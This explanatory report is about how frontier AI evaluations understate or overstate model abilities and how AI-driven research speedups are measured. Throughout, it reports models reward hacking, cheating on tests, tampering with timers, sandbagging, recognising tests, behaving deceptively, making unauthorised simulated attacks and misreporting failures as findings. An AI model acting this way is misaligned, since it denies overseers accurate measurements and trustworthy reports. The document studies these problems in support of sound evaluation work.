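Larger token budgets help much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Nearly doubling the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, added only 0.3 points. The FrontierMath gain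 is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points amounts to between one and two of them.

The budget is one part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and computing power. Another is letting the model revise its answers. When McFadyen and colleagues did this on SWE-Bench Pro, without telling the models whether their answers were right, the share of tasks solved rose by 12.7 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it.

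The exam result is harder to interpret. The model succeeded if any one of its many answers was correct, so if it learned that an answer was wrong, it could keep guessing. This scoring would be fair for an agent that can check its own work, as a programmer often can by running the code, but it would overstate what the model can do on a research question with no answer key.

Even a perfect model can fail a task if the task is faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a popular set of 500 software problems. OpenAI picked 138 that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The review found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

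About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, were faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the faulty problems could account for most of the remaining failures. As scores levelled off at around 80%, models were running out of problems that anyone could reliably solve, but a reader might have concluded that the models were reaching the limit of their ability.

Refusals also count as failures if an evaluator includes every run in the score. In Palisade's replication experiment, counting them this way would have cut GPT-5.4's success rate by more than half. Evaluators therefore ask for versions with fewer restrictions. For its cybersecurity tests, AISI has developers switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, though the model may still refuse because of its training.

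A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI found models can sometimes do this when prompted to. That finding doesn't show that models sandbag on their own initiative.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked for sandbagging in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that the model tried to work out what one of the tests was for and adjust its behaviour accordingly, but was completely wrong about the purpose in roughly 70% of samples. The model's bad guesses protected the score, but a more capable model may guess better. Even a wrong guess can distort a score if the model acts on it.

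### Scores that are too high

Contamination means a model saw test problems or their solutions during training. The same OpenAI audit checked for it by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems.

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a feature from the software's release notes. The hidden tests required that feature, but the problem description didn't mention it. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on a set of 500, although OpenAI did not establish that the model solved all of them from memory.

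Faulty problems in the set therefore lowered scores, while remembered solutions raised them. These errors don't cancel out neatly, because they affect different models by different amounts. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the set and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. A critic published a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* in response the next day.

A model can also get a high score by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), METR found that models working on RE-Bench and similar tasks exploited tests they could see, used stored answers and interfered with the timer that measured their programs' speed. One case was o3's tampering on the kernel problem. The reward-hacking benchmark paper *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that GPT-5 exploited the scoring in 18 of 789 runs on METR's tasks,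 or 2.3%.

Even a 2.3% chance of exploiting the scoring can matter, because METR's RE-Bench comparison used the best of several attempts. If an agent makes 16 independent attempts at that rate, there is about a 31% chance that at least one exploits the scoring. That attempt could easily have the highest score, and the evaluator would then report it as the agent's result.

Training may encourage models to exploit the scoring, since a model trained to maximise a score can learn whatever raises it. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison of two related models from the developer DeepSeek. The one with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, exploited the scoring in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the other. This suggests a link, but the evidence comes from a single family of models.

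Reward hacking had a much larger effect when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Its standard method counts runs with detected cheating as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

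The largest figure is clearly too high, but the smallest may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined, from more than one developer, sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, as The Decoder reported. These figures count both successful and failed attempts, and AISI's automated monitor may have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, so AISI concluded that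 the details of a model's training strongly influence how often it cheats.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluators test a model to predict what it will do in real use. If the model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in them, the prediction fails. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it believes a situation is real. Its misbehaviour rate would be 1% in tests, compared with 5% in deployment.

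A test environment can contain clues that it is a test. In April 2026, AISI reported running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. The experiment examined what an agent can find out and did not establish whether the agent would have acted differently as a result.

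It is much harder to show that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 in 24 simulated environments for OpenAI's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46% of cases, compared with 5.12% for o3. Apollo also found that GPT-5's honesty was correlated with its awareness of being tested, and at first took this as clear evidence that the awareness was making it honest. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* withdraws that interpretation. A correlation like this can have other causes. For example, the scenarios that look most artificial might also be the ones where it is easiest to be honest.

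The lower rate could therefore mean that GPT-5 was more honest than o3, that it was better at recognising tests, or both. METR anticipated a similar problem with models after GPT-5.6 Sol, which often reasoned about its test environment. METR found the model's fairly obvious misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR might worry more about a later model that behaved much better, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

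A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than in real use, if it thinks that nothing in a simulation can be harmed. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Predicting Astra's behaviour in deployment from this result would require knowing whether it believed the suppliers were real.

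These problems affect tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model that completes a difficult task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is less informative, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately underperform.

### What ten failures rule out

Even a perfectly designed test can miss an ability by chance. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding in one run, the chance that it fails *n* independent runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

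*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all ten independent runs of a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten runs about 6% of the time.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence | Expected successes in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | About 4,500 |
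| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 |

The limit is a worst case, and the true rate may well be zero. But even rates far below the limit can matter when a company runs a model thousands of times. A model with a 0.1% success rate would fail all ten test runs 99% of the time, but would succeed about ten times in 10,000 runs. That many runs is realistic, given that about 1,200 agents took part in the message boards behind the Hugging Face breach.

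How much a rare success matters depends on the harm. If the task is stealing a model's weights, one success is enough to cause the harm. To be 95% confident that 10,000 runs have no more than a 1% chance of producing even one theft, an evaluator would need about 3 million test runs without a success. Rare successes matter much less in research unless a program can check the results using little compute, because otherwise someone has to find the one good result among thousands of bad ones.

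Tests are often small. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times per task under each condition, and counted a task as within reach if the model solved it at least twice. Under that rule, a task that a model solves in 10% of attempts would count as within reach only about 8% of the time. The rule is sensible for showing that a model can do something reliably, but it would be a poor way to show that a model can't do it. In its earlier work on token budgets, AISI acknowledged that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

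The calculation also accounts only for chance. If a model fails because the task is broken or the token budget is too small, it will fail another thousand runs under the same conditions. The upper limit would then fall to 0.3%, which would badly understate what the model could do with a larger budget.

### Remedies and their limits

Better elicitation is the most direct remedy for scores that understate what a model can do. Evaluators can raise the budget until the score stops improving, and treat any score that is still rising as a minimum. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, so this gets expensive quickly. Even a score that has stopped improving may not be the model's limit, since a different scaffold might raise it again.

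Companies sometimes skip simple steps that can raise a model's score. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

A safety margin allows for errors that nobody has found. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but in one domain the company did not design its tests to establish this, explaining that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. The right size for a margin is hard to choose for any test. In AISI's cybersecurity experiment, the token budget alone changed the time horizon by a factor of seven, so an evaluator who had used the smaller budget and allowed a twofold margin would still have greatly underestimated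 the time horizon.

The main remedy for inflated scores is to read the transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did in each run. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, had AI reviewers read every run, and people then checked each suspected exploit. It counted an attempted exploit only if the model's commands themselves showed that purpose, and left out eleven borderline cases. *EvilGenie* found that an AI judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of reward hacking, so the method can work on a large scale.

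Transcripts are less useful when the model leaves no explanation of its actions. AISI found that models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked about it later, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them, but it acknowledges that it can't rule out cheating the reviewers missed.

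Keeping tasks private reduces contamination, but it also stops outsiders from finding faulty tasks, as OpenAI's reviewers did with public ones. New private tasks are also expensive to write and grade. A separate precaution is to hide some of the tests from the model, which is meant to catch solutions that work only on the visible tests. *EvilGenie* found that this added little to what the AI judge detected.

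Outside testers have less reason than a developer to accept a convenient score, but they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review, but that the public should not rely on the arrangement as formal oversight.

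METR's earlier finding that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk also relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that it had seen no sign of sandbagging or suppressed abilities. An outsider can rerun a test with a larger budget or read more transcripts, but can't easily check how training shaped the model's behaviour. According to METR, finding out whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which the usual pre-release tests don't provide.

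## How well test results predict real work

An evaluator who keeps tasks private and reads every transcript may still not know how useful a high-scoring model would be at work. Most tests use a fixed task, score the result with a program, and involve no colleagues. To find out how much these differences from real work matter, researchers have timed people working with and without AI, and have judged AI's work by the standards they apply to people's work.

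### Developers who were slower but felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects. They completed 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

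Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the reduction had been 20%.

This slowdown would have been hard to predict from test scores at the time, since the best models could already solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. One possible reason for the slowdown is that the developers knew their projects so well that AI helped them less than it would have helped a newcomer.

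Newer models have overtaken the ones in this trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, compared with about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. The finding that people misjudged their own speed may stay relevant for longer, and is a reason to be cautious about staff surveys inside AI companies.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and the new developers' time by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

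METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting problems that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

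If developers hold back even a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI reduces the total from 110 hours to 92, or 16%. If the developer submits only the first nine tasks, the trial finds no effect.

Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It also thinks developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

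OpenAI would face the same difficulty in a direct trial of its High threshold, since its researchers are probably even less willing than open-source developers to work without AI.

### Code that passes tests but that nobody would accept

The developer trials measured time, but METR has also studied whether AI-written code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before it was fixed, according to Epoch AI. Automatic tests then check whether the model's change works and whether it has broken anything else.

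METR's earliest comparison of automatic scoring with human review covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. The tasks were large, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

For that later study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 problems. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

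The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict or inconsistent reviewers can be. If the maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

On average, the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the problems. The maintainers' adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points lower, so even after the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Maintainers rejected some for poor style, but others because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the original problem.

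The test score was also a poor guide to improvement from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the approval rate barely rose because many of the additional passes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more than Opus 4, but METR describes the improvement between them as mostly in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

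It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and approval rates is growing. Approval rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. The difference in growth shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

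METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. When it checked this on 27 problems, it found only one where a valid change had failed them. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found serious flaws in more than half of the 138 problems it examined, and OpenAI has since warned that tests written for one specific human fix can be "overly strict". Both findings could be right, because OpenAI had picked problems that its model kept failing, and a change that fails an unfair test may also have other faults.

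### An employer's standard

Fixing a known bug is a narrow assignment. Epoch AI has tested models on a wider range of its own work, starting with a trial in which AI agents failed every task from one researcher's job. By October 2026 it had expanded the trial to 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each of six models received about as much context as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had one attempt per task and no human help.

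*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task, so they would have scored zero on an all-or-nothing scale. The 65% average therefore does not mean that they could do 65% of the job.

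The models were better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about what those models could do, which is the kind of elicitation error that human evaluators have to guard against.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both leading models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors and four other models on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. This is strong evidence that a top benchmark score doesn't guarantee acceptable work, but it comes from one small organisation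 with demanding standards.

Results on paid freelance work are older and much lower. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article cites the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects (six), and GPT-5 automated 1.7% (four). Of the failures, 45.6% were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now. They are also not comparable with Epoch's 65%, which includes partial credit.

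Even a large collection of professional tasks can miss much of a job. A February 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Publications* concludes that as models improve on "economic value" benchmarks, they will also become more economically useful, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. A benchmark task usually comes with everything it requires, whereas an employee has to work out what needs doing and keep track of earlier decisions.

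A benchmark's choice of fields also affects how well it predicts real work. GDPx, a benchmark from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, alignment and recursive self-improvement. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is so uneven. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering. An average across fields is therefore weak evidence about AI research, which depends heavily on a few of them.

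### What tests of a single attempt miss

The same studies can also understate what AI could do at work. Agents in METR's maintainer study could not respond to a reviewer's comments, although human developers usually go through several rounds of review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style, and a model told which unrelated code it has broken can often repair it.

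The models Epoch tested had no feedback either. The 65% average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the score could stay the same while AI does more of the organisation's work.

Most tests also measure a single agent on a fixed budget, but a company can use many agents and a much larger budget. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work by one agent, which is far more than any ordinary single-agent test would allow.

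People may have contributed to the approach. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen it. The result is still evidence that many agents can produce research that nobody would have predicted from a score on day-long tasks, though it does not show how often projects of this size fail.

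A team does better partly because it can make more attempts, as long as it can recognise a success. Agents working on a formal proof can discard failed attempts with little effort because a program can check the proof.

Copies of the same model tend to fail at the same things, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed, so extra attempts do not always help. Agents that divide up a problem and build on each other's findings may do better, as the agents behind the Hugging Face breach did when they pooled their notes. But one agent's mistake can also spread through the whole team.

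The answer to "can AI do this work?" therefore depends on the unit that an evaluator measures.

| Unit | What a test measures | What the unit adds | Closest threshold conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers to single questions | Knowledge and reasoning | None directly |
| Agent | Attempts at a whole task | Tools and the chance to correct errors | OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent" |
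| Team of agents | The result of a joint project | Division of work, shared findings and many attempts | Anthropic's and Google's conditions about replacing researchers |
| Laboratory with agents | What people and AI produce together | People who choose problems and check results | OpenAI's High level and the conditions about faster progress |

A team of agents might finish week-long research tasks by splitting them up, even if one agent working alone fails most of them. Even without a team, a laboratory might benefit greatly, because its researchers can give an agent only the parts it does well. However, a shortage of chips could cancel out much of the benefit of an excellent agent.

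METR's developer trials are the closest of these studies to the last row because they measured people and AI together. But each participant was one developer working on familiar software, while a laboratory can reorganise all its work around agents. Tests of single agents are more useful for the second row. They are weak evidence that a team of agents could not replace researchers, especially when the team's budget would be thousands of times larger.

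Cost somewhat limits this objection. Google's automation condition requires AI to cost about as much as the people it replaces, so 10,000 agents doing the work of five researchers might not qualify. For a risk such as model theft, the limit depends on what the thief could afford.

### Best performance and reliability

A model that can contribute to famous mathematics may still miscount the mugs in a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this contrast. Its 544 simple questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

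The benchmark distinguishes whether a model succeeds at least once in several tries from whether it succeeds every time, a difference that a single average can hide. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its chance of at least one success in four independent tries is about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴), while its chance of succeeding in all four is about 6% (0.5⁴).

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on best performance across a family of closely related questions. But they averaged 85.8% on reliability, which requires consistently correct answers across repeated tries and related questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most reliable, at 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between best performance and reliability ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

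These figures don't directly predict how often an agent will make mistakes at work. Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, so the set contains more pitfalls than a random sample of easy questions would. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and these matter less for an agent that mostly works with text and code. Models also answer each question in a single response, so they have no chance to notice a mistake later.

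Small error rates can add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, this rises to 90%. Agents can often undo a bad edit to a file, so mistakes matter most in steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of some data.

#### Which matters for autonomy?

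Reliability matters most if autonomy means running a business process or a computer system for weeks without help. One serious mistake can end the project, and an operator who has to check every step has not really handed over the work. A high best-case score is therefore weak evidence that a model can be relied on to work this way.

A model may not need to be reliable for its autonomy to be dangerous, since a single theft of its weights could be enough. Replication can also succeed despite many failures. If each attempt to make a copy succeeds 5% of the time, the number of copies will tend to grow as long as each copy makes more than 20 attempts before somebody removes it. An evaluator who wants to rule out this threat should therefore measure both the best a model can do and how much its failures would set it back.

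#### Which matters for research automation?

A model's best performance matters most where research results are easy to check and reuse. A laboratory needs to find a faster kernel only once to use it in every later training run. If a program can check each kernel's speed and correctness, hundreds of failed attempts use up only computing power. An unreliable model could therefore speed up this kind of research greatly, so a low average score would be poor evidence that it had not reached a threshold for research acceleration.

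Replacing researchers requires much more reliability. A replacement would have to decide which experiments to run, notice when a result comes from a faulty setup, and avoid wasting a large training run that the company cannot afford to repeat. Anthropic's replacement condition covers all of this work, so a few spectacular discoveries would not meet it. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token budget is an example of what could go wrong, because it produced a false finding that a colleague might have believed.

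In October 2026, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI could automate AI R&D was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A laboratory could therefore automate much of its research before its agents were reliable enough to work unchecked. Its output might rise quickly, but so would the number of results people had to verify, including those of its safety tests.

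## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI progress

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests by February 2026, so Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to judge whether the model could automate research. In November, Kinniment and colleagues warned that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

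METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous speedup. Developers have therefore begun to look for speedup directly, by measuring how much their researchers get done and how fast their models improve.

Google can rely on evidence about its own progress because it expects nobody else to put much more effort into machine learning research than it does. It can't make a similar assumption about a risk such as bioweapons, because attackers may put much more effort into getting dangerous help from a model than Google puts into testing it.

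### What doubling the rate means

Anthropic illustrates its threshold by supposing that its computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3-fold in a normal year. A 3-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency means that new methods need only a third of the computing power to get the same result. Together, the two gains increase effective scale 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, and because growth compounds, effective scale would increase 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

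Most of the increase would have to come from better algorithms. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold (81 / 3), which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). In this example, algorithmic research would have to go three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

### Why faster staff need not mean faster progress

Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for coding and five for everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes half a day and the project takes 5.5 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast (10 / 5.5). Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other five days of work would remain.

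A limited supply of computing power for experiments reduces the gain further. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this rule, if the supply of chips is fixed, staff who work 1.8 times as fast make research about 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require staff to become about 3.5 times as productive, which faster coding alone could not achieve in the ten-day example.

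The counter-argument is that researchers change their mix of projects when code takes less time to write. They can use the time they save to test more variations or build better tools. Kwa models this with a standard formula from economics, in which output grows with the square root of the amount of code if coding takes half of research time. Researchers who still spend half their time coding, but produce ten times as much code, would then be about 3.2 times as productive (√10), and research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The same coding tool could speed up research by 40% or 90%, depending on how useful the extra code is.

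### Asking the staff

For the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

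The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Staff were also told in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question was about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could push answers towards low risk, as could contacting only the people whose answers implied high risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but had seen only summaries of those conversations.

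METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

In other surveys, people estimate how much more work they get done. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median 4-fold increase in output, according to Kwa, while METR found an increase of around 2-fold among a wide range of engineers and researchers. Under Greenblatt's rule, a 4-fold gain would make research about 2.1 times as fast. Yet the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, put the overall effect "well short of" a doubling and described it as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment.

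One explanation is that staff overestimate their gains, as the developers in METR's first productivity trial did. Another is that the gains are real but limited chips or research judgment hold back progress more than the rule assumes. A survey can't tell these explanations apart, because employees can at best report on their own work.

### Counting code

The share of code that AI writes becomes less informative as it nears 100%, while the amount of code can keep growing. Kwa cites Anthropic's figures for code merged (accepted into the company's shared code) per contributor, which was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, so its share could not have shown the later growth.

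Kwa estimates that 8 times as much code means researchers are about 2.8 times (√8) as productive. By Greenblatt's rule, research would then be 1.77 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the effect was less than a doubling.

This estimate doesn't depend much on how easily code can substitute for other work. In the ten-day example, where every project needs a fixed amount of code, code output could at most double. An 8-fold rise therefore suggests that researchers have found uses for a lot of extra code or are producing code of little value.

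Kwa considers both possibilities. In METR's first developer trial, AI-assisted changes were roughly 1.8 times as long, although the trial had only ten developers and the confidence interval was 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, and AI helps less with important code than with routine code, the productivity gain falls to around 2-fold. Some new code may also be barely useful, such as a tool for displaying a project's tasks that nobody would have written by hand. A reader commented on Kwa's post that faster coding lets a team test more ideas, but the team may find good ideas about as often as before.

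Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research and development is done by AI, including work other than coding, and reporting how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations check the figures. Those checks could make the figures more trustworthy, but AI's share of the work can grow without the work getting faster.

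### The slope of a capability index

Measuring the models instead of the staff avoids many of these problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a statistical model to jointly estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, that includes its unreleased models. If scores rise by more points per year than they used to, progress on the tested tasks has probably sped up.

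Anthropic's estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI progress rose during 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated progress at at least 1.5 times the old rate in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model. Recent unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times.

The last figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speedup since October 2025, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving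 its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3.

The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's real improvement would be larger than the combined data suggest.

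The choice of models also matters because there are only a few of them. Mythos belongs to a more capable family than Opus, so its arrival may have caused a single jump that looks like a steeper trend when fitted with a straight line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

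Another weakness is that a ten-point rise may not represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, because the spacing of the scores depends on the statistical model. If the same improvement added more points near the top, steady improvement could look like an acceleration.

### Algorithmic efficiency

METR advised Anthropic to track algorithmic efficiency because it could give earlier warning than the abilities of finished models. It is also closer to what researchers produce, since it excludes the effect of buying more chips.

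In practice, efficiency gains from research are hard to separate from gains from having more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a new model design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run but by a factor of 4 in one that is 100,000 times larger. A company that tested the design only at small scale would miss most of its value. A company that measured efficiency in ever larger runs would credit its researchers with a gain that partly came from having more chips. Davidson guesses that companies measure every few months, which would keep this error small, and asks them to publish the data.

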